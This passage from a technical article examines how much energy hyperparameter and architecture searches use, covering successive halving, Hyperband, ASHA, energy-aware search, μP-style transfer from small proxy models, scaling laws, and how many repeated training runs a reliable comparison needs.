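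Hyperband draws new configurations for each search, so it gives other slow starters a better chance but does not return to those it has already dropped. The table shows how likely each method is to find one of the best 5% of configurations, first if early rankings are always right and then if the best 5% are the slow starters described above.

| Method | Configurations | Cost in full runs | Early rankings right | Best ones start slowly |
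|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full training of all | 81 | 81 | 98% | 98% |
| Successive halving, first cut after 1 unit | 81 | 5 | 98% | 0% |
| Successive halving, first cut after 9 units | 81 | 27 | 98% | 98% |
| Hyperband | 128 | 21 | over 99% | 64% |
| Random search at Hyperband's cost | 21 | 21 | 66% | 66% |

If the best configurations start slowly, Hyperband does no better than a random search that uses the same amount of compute. If early rankings are reliable, it does much better than random search but uses four times as much compute as successive halving alone. Hyperband therefore protects against misleading early rankings, and whether that protection is worth the energy depends on how much a team already knows about its models.

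When Lisha Li and colleagues tuned a small network for recognizing handwritten digits, a search that began with 27 configurations and waited three passes before the first cut did better than the most aggressive search. Hyperband came close to it. But on two of three harder image datasets, the most aggressive search easily beat every other method, including Hyperband.

On these three datasets, Hyperband was over 20 times as fast as random search, measured in training steps. With the compute of five full runs, it often found a configuration about as good as those other methods found after 50. Hyperband can therefore cut compute by 90% or more even compared with random search, at least on small image networks like these.

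Users can also combine Hyperband with Bayesian optimization. *Hyperparameter optimization in deep multi-target prediction* (2022) describes one such method, BOHB, which starts with random configurations and then uses a statistical model of their results to find better ones. Hyperband still sets how long each configuration trains.

### Running the search on many machines

Successive halving selects which configurations to keep only after every configuration in a round has finished. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) explains that some configurations take much longer than others, so machines that finish early waste electricity while they stand idle.

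In *A System for Massively Parallel Hyperparameter Tuning*, Liam Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2018) introduced ASHA, an asynchronous version that avoids the wait. Whenever a machine becomes free, ASHA looks for a configuration that is in the best third (or quarter) of those that have finished the same round so far, and moves it to the next round. If there is none, the machine starts a new configuration.

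Some configurations move up too early because better ones have not finished yet. The expected number of these mistakes is roughly the square root of the number of configurations, or about 9 for 81 configurations. In the example above, nine extra trials of three units would add 27 units, about 7% of the search.

Running ASHA on more machines saves time but can use more energy. In one test, a single machine took nearly 400 minutes to find a good configuration, and 25 machines took about 40. The 25 machines used around 1,000 machine-minutes in total, 2.5 times as many as the single machine, because they started far more configurations than the task required. On a harder task, 25 machines were about 25 times as fast as one, so total machine time was about the same.

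In their largest test, Liam Li and colleagues used 500 machines to tune a language model. ASHA found a good configuration in the time of one full run, but using 500 machines for that long takes as much compute as 500 full runs. ASHA was about three times as fast as Google's Vizier service. The researchers had to leave out Vizier's early stopping because of a bug, so the comparison gives little evidence of how ASHA would do against another method that stops weak runs.

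The software company Determined AI built ASHA into its commercial platform. By default, the platform keeps the best quarter of configurations in each round and runs three searches, which make their first cut after 1/256, 1/64 and 1/16 of a full run. About 70% of configurations go into the most aggressive search. The average configuration uses 4% of a full run, about twice as much as if all of them went into that search. The developers left out the two least aggressive searches to make tuning faster, so a configuration that needs more than 1/16 of a run to show its quality can be dropped too early in any of the three.

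### Predicting how a run will end

Successive halving compares configurations by their current results. Another approach is to extend each run's learning curve, the record of how accuracy or loss has changed during training, to estimate its final result, and to stop the run if it is unlikely to beat the best one so far. This can allow a run that starts slowly to continue if its loss is still falling steeply when the others have flattened out.

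The prediction depends on assumptions about the shape of the curve, which can be wrong. In tests by Lisha Li and colleagues, Bayesian optimization with learning-curve prediction was up to 7 times as fast as random search, while Hyperband was over 20 times as fast. But the Bayesian method did better than Hyperband on one of the three datasets, a large collection of house numbers in street photographs.

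*Energy-aware neural architecture selection and hyperparameter optimization* (Frey, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) uses estimates of training speed to rank candidate hyperparameters and network designs before training has finished. According to *Energy Concerns with HPC Systems and Applications* (2023), a survey of energy use in high-performance computing, this can save up to 90% of the time and energy of full training.

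Vijay Gadepally, one of Frey's co-authors, described such a method to MIT News. It measures how fast each configuration is learning, predicts its final performance and stops the weak ones. He said it could identify early on 10 models out of 100 that would include the best one. Foy (2023), in *New tools are available to help reduce the energy that AI models devour*, reported that the method cut the energy used for training by 80%.

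An 80% saving is about what one would expect from stopping weaker runs early. If a team trained 100 models for a tenth of their full length and then finished only the best 10, it would use as much compute as 19 full runs, 81% less than training all 100.

The 80% and 90% figures apply to teams that would otherwise train every candidate to the end. A team that uses successive halving already saves most of that energy, and switching to learning-curve prediction might increase its energy use. Prediction could still be worthwhile if it keeps good configurations that successive halving would drop.

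### Including energy in the objective

A search guided only by accuracy may select configurations that take a lot of energy to train. In one of the tests by Liam Li and colleagues, BOHB tended to select configurations that took longer to train, so it finished fewer runs in the time available and did worse than random sampling with the same kind of early stopping.

Hyperparameters can greatly change how much energy a single run uses. In *The Power of Training*, Geißler, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tried 16 combinations of batch size and learning rate on two tasks. The worst combination used up to five times as much energy as the best to reach the same accuracy. Batch size mainly affected the energy used in each pass through the data, because a poor choice left the GPU partly idle. The learning rate affected how many passes the model needed.

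The factor of five compares the best and worst combinations, so it overstates what a team with reasonable settings could save. In *Can Adjusting Hyperparameters Lead to Green Deep Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) started from the default settings of five published models and changed one hyperparameter at a time. Some changes reduced energy use without lowering accuracy. For example, a lower learning rate saved an average of 1.6 kilojoules of GPU energy, or less than half a watt-hour, in training a small image network.

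Geißler and colleagues then made energy use part of the search in *Spend More to Save More (SM2)* (2024), a form of successive halving that starts with eight batch sizes. The method trains briefly with each on a quarter of the data, testing 20 learning rates along the way, and drops the worse half after each trial. Each configuration's score is 75% performance, 12.5% energy per pass and 12.5% learning rate. The learning rate is included because a higher stable rate should shorten training.

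To measure the saving, the researchers ran the same search with a score that counted only performance. They also trained each model once in the ordinary way.

| GPU energy in watt-hours | Search on performance only | Search including energy | Saving | One ordinary run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, images | 49.7 | 45.8 | 8% | 26.0 |
| LSTM, household electricity use | 28.0 | 14.8 | 47% | 16.4 |
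| Transformer, text | 48.5 | 40.7 | 16% | 69.4 |

This is a much stricter baseline than a grid search or full training of every candidate, because both searches already stop weak configurations early. The saving was largest for the LSTM, for which small batches were very inefficient. The first two models performed equally well with either score, but the Transformer's 16% saving came with predictions that were about 15% worse.

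The last column also shows that, for the LSTM and the Transformer, the whole search, including training the chosen configuration, used less energy than one ordinary run. The paper's "parity" column makes this hard to see because it divides the energy of the search by that of the ordinary run for ResNet-18, but does the reverse for the other two models.

In 2018, *HyperPower*, by Stamoulis, Cai and colleagues, presented a hyperparameter search with limits on power and memory. The method estimates a network's power draw with little computation, so it can reject a configuration that would exceed the limit before training it. Geißler and colleagues nevertheless describe their later work as the first to take energy into account in hyperparameter search.

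Searches that use energy readings from very short trials also need accurate measurements. In *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks*, Kocher, Wassermann and colleagues (2025) compared readings from Nvidia's command-line tool with those from an external power meter. The correlation was 0.99 for complete training runs but only 0.64 for single passes through the data. In 39% of the passes, the tool took at most ten readings. Reading the same sensor through Nvidia's programming library solved the problem. An early-stopping search that relied on the faulty readings could drop an efficient configuration by mistake.

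More recent work has focused on the energy a model uses after training. *Optimising for Energy Efficiency and Performance in Machine Learning* (Dos Santos Ferreira, Paleyes and Lawrence, 2026) presented ECOpt, a Bayesian method that looks for the best trade-offs between a model's accuracy and its energy efficiency in use. ECOpt does not try to minimize the energy used by the search.

In one experiment, ECOpt tested 200 of 7,680 possible designs for an image network in 61 minutes and reached an accuracy of 76%. The researchers compared this with an earlier random search on similar networks, which took three days and reached 71%. But the earlier search used a much older GPU, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the search method.

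Of the seven best designs that ECOpt found, the most efficient processed 14% more images per joule than the most accurate, but its accuracy was only 47%.

A simpler experiment gave a much larger saving. ECOpt tried ten batch sizes for generating text with Google's Gemma 3 model on a server. The best was 38 times as efficient as processing one request at a time. Generating 4,802 tokens at that batch size would save as much energy as the search used, which was 18.6 watt-hours. A busy service would already process requests in batches, so its saving would be smaller.

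### How architecture search became cheaper

Early architecture searches trained each candidate network separately, and Google's 2019 search for the Evolved Transformer still did so. Researchers have since found ways to avoid most of this training.

One way to reduce the number of training runs is to share weights. Researchers train a single large network, called a super-network, that contains all the possible components, instead of training thousands of separate networks. At each point in the network, a set of adjustable numbers controls how much each component contributes. Training alternates between improving the weights and adjusting these numbers, and researchers then keep the components with the highest values. The search takes about as much computation as training one large network, or a few. Kocher and colleagues describe this approach as significantly more efficient than searches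 based on evolution or trial and error, but less flexible, because it usually chooses among small components within a fixed overall layout.

Some newer methods score candidates without training them. They calculate a measure from each untrained network that tends to correlate with final accuracy, then train only the most promising designs. Scoring a candidate this way takes very little computation, but a poor measure can lead the search to worse designs.

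Researchers who study search methods can also use a benchmark table, which records the results of training all or a large part of a set of network designs. They can then test a new search method by looking up results instead of training networks. If the set is too large to train completely, a statistical model estimates the missing results. *EC-NAS*, by Bakhtiarifard, Igel and Selvan, provides a table of this kind that includes energy use, so researchers can also test methods that look for energy-efficient networks.

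Building a table takes a lot of energy upfront. Suppose researchers built one by training all 7,680 designs in the ECOpt experiment. If each search would otherwise train 200 designs of average energy use, the table would save energy only after 38 searches. Researchers can easily run that many searches on a popular table, because they usually repeat each search many times to compare methods fairly.

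These tables reduce the energy used to develop search methods, but they are little help to a team that needs a network for a new task. They contain results only for the designs and datasets their creators chose, so the team still has to train candidates on its own data.

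## Tuning small models and transferring the settings

Even an efficient search uses too much electricity if it trains large models at full size. By Morrison and colleagues' figures, the main pretraining run of the larger Olmo 3 model used about 1.4 GWh. A hundred such runs would have used about 140 GWh, more than eleven times as much as the whole project. Successive halving would still have used about 7 GWh, as much as five full runs.

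Developers of large models therefore search with a small proxy model and carry the settings over to the full-size one. The compute for a training run is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens, so a proxy with a tenth of the weights and a tenth of the data needs about 1% of the compute. A hundred trials at 1% each use as much compute as the final run, and a hundred at 0.1% use a tenth as much. For the larger Olmo 3 model, the search would take about 1,400 MWh in the first case and 140 MWh in the second.

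The best settings for a small model are often wrong for a large one, so researchers either rescale the network to keep the best settings the same, or measure how those settings change with model size and fit a formula.

### Why the best learning rate depends on width

In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained simple networks with hidden layers between 256 and 8,192 units wide. In the usual setup, the best learning rate shifted by about a factor of ten over this range, and the best rate for the narrowest network gave very poor results in the widest. Searches on language models show a similar shift. *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (2026) reports that the best learning rate for AdamW, the standard optimizer (the algorithm that updates the weights), was 0.0019 for a model with 124 million weights and 0.00085 for one with 760 million.

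Each unit in a layer multiplies the outputs of the n units before it by n weights and sums the products. Before training, the weights are random, so positive and negative products largely cancel and the sum grows only with √n. Developers compensate by making the starting weights smaller by the same factor. The changes made in training, by contrast, all push the sum in the same direction, so their combined effect grows with n.

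Suppose every input is about 1 in size and the optimizer changes each weight by 0.001 per step. With 256 inputs, one step moves the sum by about 0.26. With 4,096 inputs, it moves the sum by about 4.1, roughly four times a starting value of around 1. Dividing the learning rate by 16, the ratio of the widths, brings the change back to 0.26.

Lowering the rate for the whole network would create a new problem. The embedding layer, which turns each token into a list of numbers, changes its output by the same amount per step at any width, so at a sixteenth of the rate it would hardly learn. Maximal update parametrization, or μP, scales each part of the network separately. When the width grows by a factor of m, the rules for AdamW and its predecessor Adam are:

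| Part of the network | Learning rate | Variance of starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | unchanged | unchanged |
| Hidden layers | divided by m | divided by m |
| Output layer | divided by m | divided by m² |

The usual setup does not change any of the learning rates and divides the hidden and output variance by m. μP also changes how the model scales its attention scores, which determine how much each token draws on the others. Under μP's rules, every layer's output changes by a similar amount per step at any width, and the best base learning rate hardly changes.

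A coding mistake can stop the settings from transferring without causing an obvious failure. Yang and colleagues recommend training models of several widths for a few steps and checking that no layer's outputs grow or shrink with width. This test uses almost no energy.

Some settings do not transfer even when the code is correct. Dropout and weight decay, which keep a model from memorizing its training data, depend on the amount of data, which μP does not account for.

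### The GPT-3-size test

The largest test in the 2022 paper used a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights. The proxy was 256 units wide instead of 4,096 and had about 40 million weights. The team ran 467 random trials, 350 of them on 4 billion tokens and 117 on 16 billion, while the full model trained on 300 billion. The cost of tuning relative to the final run was:

40 million × (350 × 4 billion + 117 × 16 billion) ÷ (6.7 billion × 300 billion) = 6.5%

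The paper rounds this up to 7%. More than half of it went to the 117 longer trials, which the team ran to check the results of the short ones. Both gave the same answer, so the team could have tuned with the short trials alone and used under 3%.

The tuned model reached a validation loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a baseline rerun with GPT-3's original settings, and it scored about as well as the published GPT-3 model twice its size. If the settings alone explain this, the search saved several times the energy it used in a single final run. But the comparison was flawed, because the baseline used a different attention mechanism by mistake. The tuned model's training also kept breaking down (diverging) until the team switched from 16-bit to 32-bit arithmetic, and they lacked the resources to repeat the baseline that way.

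The 7% is a share of arithmetic operations, so the share of energy could differ. More precise arithmetic normally takes more energy per operation, which would have raised the final run's electricity use. But very small models use GPUs inefficiently, which would have raised the trials' electricity use.

For smaller targets, the same kind of search is a much larger share of the total. The team also tuned BERT-large, a language model with 350 million weights, using 256 trials on a proxy with 13 million. Each trial took about 1/220 of the compute of a full run, so the search used roughly as much compute as pretraining the model once. That search also supplied settings for the smaller BERT-base, however. A proxy doesn't have to grow with the target, so the 467 trials for GPT-3 would take only 0.65% of the compute of a final run ten times as large.

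A team can also use the energy saved by tuning a small model to run more trials. In a translation test, 64 trials at a quarter of the width used about as much energy as five at full width. Yang and colleagues repeated each search 25 times. The small trials gave a slightly better median translation score (35.3 against 35.0) and much more consistent results. When they copied settings from the narrow model without μP, training diverged.

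### Depth, batch size and training length

A final run can differ from its proxy in depth as well as width. Each layer adds its output to a running total, so more layers mean larger combined changes per step. In *Don't be lazy*, Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) multiplied each layer's contribution by 1/L^α, where L is the number of layers, and compared α = 0.5 with α = 1. Only α = 1, with matching changes to other settings, kept the best learning rate stable from 2 to 128 layers. They called this version CompleteP.

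CompleteP also reduced the compute needed for the large runs, because they no longer trained with poor settings. For models with 1.9 billion weights, it reached the same loss as μP with 11.8% less compute when each method used its best combination of depth and width, and with 34.4% less for a model 179 layers deep. Few developers train such deep, narrow models, so 11.8% is the better guide to the usual saving.

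The choice of α is still in dispute. Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025), in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch & Duration*, found that settings transferred across depth with either value. Removing the extra normalization layers in their network did not reproduce the failure that Dey and colleagues saw at α = 0.5.

The same researchers, most of them at Apple, extended the rules to batch size and training length:

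learning rate ∝ √(batch size ÷ training tokens)

Quadrupling the batch size doubles the learning rate, and training on 16 times as many tokens with the same batch size cuts it to a quarter. Weight decay changes in the same proportion. Earlier studies fitted exponents between 0.3 and 0.7 for training length, depending on model size, so the square root, an exponent of 0.5, is within that range but may not be exact for every model.

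Small models also make it possible to tune settings that would take too much compute to tune at full size. Mlodozeniec and colleagues used a model with 50 million weights to search for separate learning rates and other settings for 13 types of component. At that size, a model that used the same settings for every component needed 2.3 times as much training to reach the same loss. When they transferred the tuned settings to a run with over 400 times the compute, the advantage fell to around 1.3 times.

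That still saves more than a fifth of the large run's compute, about as much as 90 to 145 of the small trials use. A search with more trials than that would save energy overall only if developers reused the settings or trained something larger. The researchers also noticed that the advantage shrinks slowly with scale, so the energy saved would grow more slowly than the size of the run.

### Models made of experts

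Many recent language models use a mixture of experts. Each layer contains many small networks, the experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. This design adds settings, such as those for the router that picks the experts. It also gives developers new ways to enlarge a model, by adding experts or making them larger.

Jiang, Bordelon and colleagues (2026) worked out scaling rules for mixture-of-experts models in *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Experts Layers*. They tuned a model that used 38 million weights per token and found that the best learning rate and starting weights also worked best in models with up to about 2 billion weights in total. This was true when they scaled width, depth, the number of experts and the size of experts, with every model trained on 1 billion tokens.

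The rules require the fraction of experts in use to stay the same. If each token goes to one expert in four, each expert processes about a quarter of the tokens in a batch. At one in 32, it processes about 3%, so its updates are noisier and the best settings may differ. A team that tries several fractions will probably have to tune each one separately.

### The Step Law and its fixed cost

Instead of keeping the best settings constant, researchers can measure how they change. Houyi Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), most of them at the Chinese developer StepFun, did this on a very large scale in *Predictable Scale*. They trained 3,700 language models with different sizes, amounts of data, learning rates and batch sizes, using nearly 1 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 processors and about 100 trillion tokens. The resulting formulas, which they call the Step Law, give the best learning rate η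 and batch size B (in tokens) for a model with N weights and D training tokens:

η = 1.79 × N^(−0.713) × D^0.307

B = 0.58 × D^0.571

For 1 billion weights and 100 billion tokens, the Step Law gives a learning rate of about 0.0016 and a batch size of 1.1 million tokens. The team had not used this case to fit the law. They trained 120 models of this size to find the best settings, and the Step Law's settings gave a loss 0.09% above the lowest they found. Four earlier formulas gave losses 0.4% to 1% above that minimum.

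Those small gaps in loss correspond to larger gaps in compute, because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in compute. At that ratio, a 0.09% gap in loss corresponds to about 2% of a training run's compute, and a 0.9% gap to about 18%. However, the test favored the Step Law, which was fitted to models trained in the same way as the test models. The older formulas came from other setups, some of which ended training at a higher learning rate.

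If the Step Law experiments used as much energy per GPU-hour as the final Olmo 3 runs, they consumed up to 1.3 GWh, two thirds as much as all those runs together. This total does not grow as more projects use the formulas, which anyone can now apply with a calculator. Divided among 100 projects, it comes to at most 13 MWh each.

Whether the study saves energy overall depends on what those projects would have done otherwise. Suppose each would have used 7% as much energy on a proxy search as on its final run, as in the GPT-3 test. For models like the larger Olmo 3, that is 100 MWh each, so 13 projects would save as much energy as the study used. For models that take 10 MWh to train, it would take nearly 1,900 projects. Projects that still run their own search to check the formula save less energy or none.

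The Step Law also conflicts with the square-root rule from Mlodozeniec and colleagues. For 16 times as much data, the Step Law raises the learning rate by a factor of 2.3 and the batch size by a factor of 4.9. With that larger batch, the square-root rule would lower the learning rate by almost half. The two teams treated weight decay and the end of training differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. A developer should therefore use a formula with the training setup it was developed for, rather than combine parts of several formulas.

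The settings don't have to be exact. Houyi Li and colleagues found that moderate changes to the learning rate or batch size around the optimum barely affect the loss. Dey and colleagues likewise found that the learning rate mattered less when they trained each model on an amount of data suited to its size. Skipping fine-grained searches near the optimum is therefore an easy way to save energy.

*Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz* (2026) describes a newer approach that reuses logs of past training runs from varied sources. A neural network fitted to these logs predicts a model's loss from its full list of settings. The method doesn't need a formula chosen in advance, and each published log adds to its data without another training run.

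### Predicting a large model's performance

Developers also use small models to decide how large the final model should be, how long to train it and which design to choose. They rely on scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as models and datasets grow. A common form, known as the Chinchilla law, is:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and unlimited data. Developers estimate the five constants by training a series of small models, then use these constants to calculate the loss of a large one.

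*Unraveling the Mystery of Scaling Laws* (2024) explains how to estimate such constants from models with only 1 million to 60 million weights. The constants depend on the data, the way the text is split into tokens and the length of text the model handles at once, so a team that changes any of these may have to estimate the constants again.

A series of small models of increasing size is sometimes called a model ladder. Suppose its models have 1%, 2%, 5% and 10% of the target model's weights, and the training data grows in proportion. Training them takes 0.01%, 0.04%, 0.25% and 1% of the target's compute, or 1.3% in total. The largest accounts for more than three quarters of this, so adding another model at the small end would barely change the total, while adding one with 20% of the weights would roughly quadruple it.

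The fit is accurate only if every model on the ladder has good settings. With ten trials at each size, the ladder above would use 13% as much compute as the final run, instead of 1.3%. Hyperparameter transfer or a formula such as the Step Law avoids most of those trials, so it is useful even to teams that can easily tune their final model.

Developers want to predict performance on particular tasks as well as loss. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2025) used model ladders to establish scaling laws for task performance in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*. López-Rauhut and colleagues cite that work among the methods that let developers of text models experiment on small proxies.

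Qiu and colleagues' conversion equates a 1% error in predicted loss with an error of about 20% in compute. A prediction with that error may be accurate enough to choose a model's size, but not to choose between two designs whose efficiency differs by 10%.

### One run for several training lengths

Fitting a scaling law also requires results for several training lengths, and each length normally needs its own run. The learning rate typically falls gradually to almost zero by the planned end of training. Halfway through, it is still high, so the model at that point is worse than one trained on a schedule half as long.

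A constant learning rate with a short final decay avoids most of the repetition. The team trains one long run at a constant rate and saves copies of the model during it. To get the result for a shorter run, the team takes a copy saved shortly before that length and trains it briefly while lowering the rate to near zero. The long run continues from the same copy at the constant rate.

Suppose a team wants results for 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of training. Separate runs would take 15 units. If the decay takes up the last tenth of each length, the shared run takes 7.2 units and the four decays take 1.5, for a total of 8.7. This saves 42% of the compute, and adding another length in between requires only one more decay.

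The saving may come with some loss of accuracy. Under the square-root rule, the best learning rate for the shortest of these runs would be 2.8 times that for the longest, but the shared run can use only one rate. Mlodozeniec and colleagues derived the rule for a gradually falling rate and warn that it may not hold for other schedules, so the size of the error is uncertain. They also tested 4,842 schedules at five training lengths. The best schedule for a short run was never the beginning of the best schedule for a longer run, which is why each length needs its own decay.

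### Rankings that change with size

A small experiment can also mislead a team about which method or dataset is better. The best-studied case involves new optimizers, including Muon, SOAP and Shampoo, which adjust a layer's weights together as a matrix instead of one by one. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen and Hall (2025) compared ten optimizers at four model sizes. The best of the new ones trained 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 100 million weights, but only 1.1 times as fast on models with 1.2 billion.

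Someone relying on the small test would have picked a good optimizer but overestimated its value. A 1.4x speed-up saves 29% of training compute and a 1.1x speed-up saves 9%, ignoring the new optimizers' slight extra computation per step.

Qiu and colleagues, however, found a speed-up of about 1.4 times that held from 190 million to 1.4 billion weights when they used scaling rules like μP's, derived for each optimizer. When they left the learning rates unscaled, the advantage quickly disappeared as the models grew. They suspect that other studies saw shrinking gains because the larger models had poorer settings. This is plausible, but careful tuning was central to Wen and Hall's comparison, and neither team tested models above 1.4 billion weights. It is therefore unclear how much these optimizers would save in a run the size of Olmo 3's.

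Poor settings can also distort comparisons between network shapes. A 2020 study found the best results when a model's width was about 100 times its number of layers, and many developers have kept close to that ratio. Dey and colleagues repeated the comparison with CompleteP and found that a ratio of about 10 was nearly as efficient. Without a rule for adjusting settings to depth, the deeper models had trained with unsuitable settings, so they looked worse than they were.

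Sometimes a ranking really does change with size. Consider two datasets whose loss depends on the scale of training s, measured relative to a small test:

- Dataset A: loss = 2.00 + 1.00 / s^0.3
- Dataset B: loss = 1.90 + 1.20 / s^0.3

In the small test, dataset A has a lower loss than dataset B, 3.00 against 3.10. At ten times the scale they are almost equal, and at 100 times B has the lower loss, 2.20 against 2.25. A team that tested only at the small scale would choose the wrong dataset, however often it repeated the test. Tests at a quarter and half of the small scale would reveal the problem with little extra compute, because B's disadvantage falls from 0.20 to 0.15 to 0.10 as the scale increases.

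Rankings can also change during a run. Partway through training, the tuned GPT-3-size model was doing worse than the rerun with the original settings, and it moved ahead only as its learning rate approached zero. A team that compared them at that point would have kept the worse one. Wen and Hall recommend comparing optimizers only at the end of training, even though this takes more compute than stopping early.

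### Where a small model is a poor substitute

Some problems do not appear in small models. In the GPT-3-size test, some numbers became too small for 16-bit arithmetic to represent, and the full-size model diverged even though the settings had worked well on the proxy. Developers can reduce this risk by training one or two intermediate-size models before the final run. An intermediate model that uses 5% as much energy as the final run is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of wasting a full run by more than five percentage points.

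A proxy model can also be too small for its settings to transfer. Yang and colleagues found that transfer generally worked for language models at least 256 units wide and 4 layers deep, trained for at least 5,000 steps. If the attention components are too narrow, results vary so much between settings that a random search may pick a poor setting. Widening only those components solved the problem with little extra computation.

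The methods above mostly concern pretraining, which accounted for 41% of Olmo 3's development compute. Even perfect transfer could have saved only part of that 41%, because many of the experiments tested data or design choices instead of hyperparameters. Later stages usually have much less data. When fine-tuning BERT, where preventing overfitting is essential, Yang and colleagues chose settings by hand on the full-size model instead of transferring them. In reinforcement learning, a small model may also solve too few practice problems to show which rewards would help a larger one.

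Researchers also need to check that small-scale results hold for new kinds of model, such as Moshi. López-Rauhut and colleagues suggest that researchers could do most ablations on smaller models and datasets, or with much shorter training. Running Moshi's ablations and safety analyses at a tenth of the size would have saved about 10% of the project's compute. But to trust the smaller ablations, Kyutai would first have had to repeat some of them at several sizes, and the energy this used would have reduced the saving.

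## Which repeated runs are needed and which are wasted

Some repeated runs are needed to check whether a result depends on luck, and without them a comparison between two methods can mean very little. Others happen because a job crashed, someone entered the wrong setting or another team never published its code, and these use energy without adding information.

### Why identical settings give different scores

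Two runs with different random seeds start from different weights and process the data in a different order, so over thousands of steps they drift toward different final weights. Even runs with the same seed can differ a little, because GPUs don't always carry out parallel calculations in the same order.

Varying either the starting weights or the data order alone produces most of the spread in loss seen when both vary. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports tests on language models with 300 million weights, with five runs for each source of randomness. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082 when both varied, 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the data order varied.

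Benchmark scores can be much less stable than the loss. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained models with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, using eight seeds. Accuracy varied greatly between seeds, even with the same data order, though it was relatively stable on the HellaSwag benchmark.

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured the sources of variation one at a time, with 200 runs for each, on five tasks involving images, text and proteins. The random choice of examples for training and testing caused the most variance. Starting weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as data order or repeating the hyperparameter search with different random choices. A team that varies only the starting weights will therefore underestimate the uncertainty in its results.

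The balance between run-to-run variance and test-sampling error can vary with the kind of training. In the fine-tuning experiments in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), variance between training runs was about twice as large as the test-sampling error that papers usually report.

The problem is worse in reinforcement learning, where a model's own random choices affect the data it learns from. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games. Papers in the field usually report 3 to 10 runs, but reliable median scores on this benchmark required 50 to 100 runs. One algorithm that looked worse than another in the published scores was probably better.

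### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose two methods differ by d on average, and the score of each varies between runs with standard deviation s. With n runs per method, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of s√(2/n). To be significant at the 5% level, the observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors. For an 80% chance of this, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Solving d = 2.8 × s√(2/n) for n gives:

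n ≈ 16 × (s/d)²

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs, and the energy they use depends on the model. In *Investigating the Performance and Energy Costs of Replicating Band-Split RNN*, Magron, Serizel and Douwes (2026) studied a network that separates a song into vocals, bass, drums and other sounds. They estimated that training a small version for all four parts took 168 kWh, compared with about 1.4 GWh for the main pretraining run of the larger Olmo 3 model.

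| True difference | Runs per method | Energy for both methods, small music model | Energy for both methods, larger Olmo 3 model | Chance that one run of each picks the better method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice s | 4 | 1.3 MWh | 11 GWh | 92% |
| Equal to s | 16 | 5.4 MWh | 45 GWh | 76% |
| Half of s | 63 | 21 MWh | 176 GWh | 64% |

The rule assumes the team already knows s. A team that has to estimate s from the same few runs needs five or six runs per method in the first row instead of four.

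Published improvements on the tasks that Bouthillier and colleagues studied averaged about twice the standard deviation, so four to six runs would often be enough. For smaller gains, they recommend 29 runs to confirm that one method beats another at least 75% of the time, which corresponds to a difference slightly smaller than one standard deviation. They recommend more than 16 runs mainly because they want a 95% chance of detecting a real difference. For an 80% chance, their formula gives 17.

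Extra runs are also wasted if the team analyzes them badly. In simulations by Bouthillier and colleagues, comparing single runs missed about 75% of meaningful improvements and gave a false positive about 10% of the time. Averaging 50 runs but accepting only gains at least as large as a typical published gain missed about 90%, because that fixed threshold did not depend on how precise the averages were. A test based on how often one method beat the other missed only about 30%, with no additional training.

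The music study shows how easily a single run can mislead. With three seeds, the small model's average score had a standard deviation of about 0.1 decibels (dB). To save energy, Magron and colleagues then ran each variant once and treated differences below 0.1 dB as insignificant. But the difference between two single runs varies more than either run does. Two equally good variants would differ by 0.2 dB or more, a gap the study counted as large, about 16% of the time.

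### Why the largest models get one run

At the scale of the larger Olmo 3 model, even the easiest comparison in the table would use almost as much energy as the whole Olmo 3 project did. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) notes that repeats with new seeds are uncommon in pretraining comparisons, and cites two recent comparisons, on models with 1 to 8 billion weights, that used a single run per method. *SPICE* (2026), which presents a method for training language models across many machines, also used one run per configuration and put the compute into tuning rather than repeats. This can be sensible, because extra seeds don't correct a comparison in which one method had better settings.

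A final run produces a usable model as well as an experimental result. Training the larger Olmo 3 model again would only give the team a second model of about the same quality.

During development, researchers often need only a reasonable guess. If two designs differ by half of s, a single run of each picks the worse one 36% of the time, but the team then loses only half of s. A 36% chance of error is far too high for a published claim that one design is better.

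One run can be enough even for publication if the effect is large. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) found that a short initial phase of training on artificial sequences raised the average benchmark scores of a language model with 3 billion weights by 1.7 to 1.9 points across three seeds. The baseline's standard deviation was only about 0.25 points.

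A single run can't show how often training fails. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* reports three runs of one variant at 1.3 billion weights, of which one diverged and two succeeded. A team that ran the variant only once would have concluded either that it was stable or that it didn't work.

### Getting more information from each repeat

Pairing is the cheapest improvement. A team gives both methods the same seed, data order and data split in each pair of runs, then analyzes the difference within each pair. Luck that affects both methods equally cancels out. If the scores in a pair have a correlation of r, the number of runs per method falls to:

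n ≈ 16 × (1 − r) × (s/d)²

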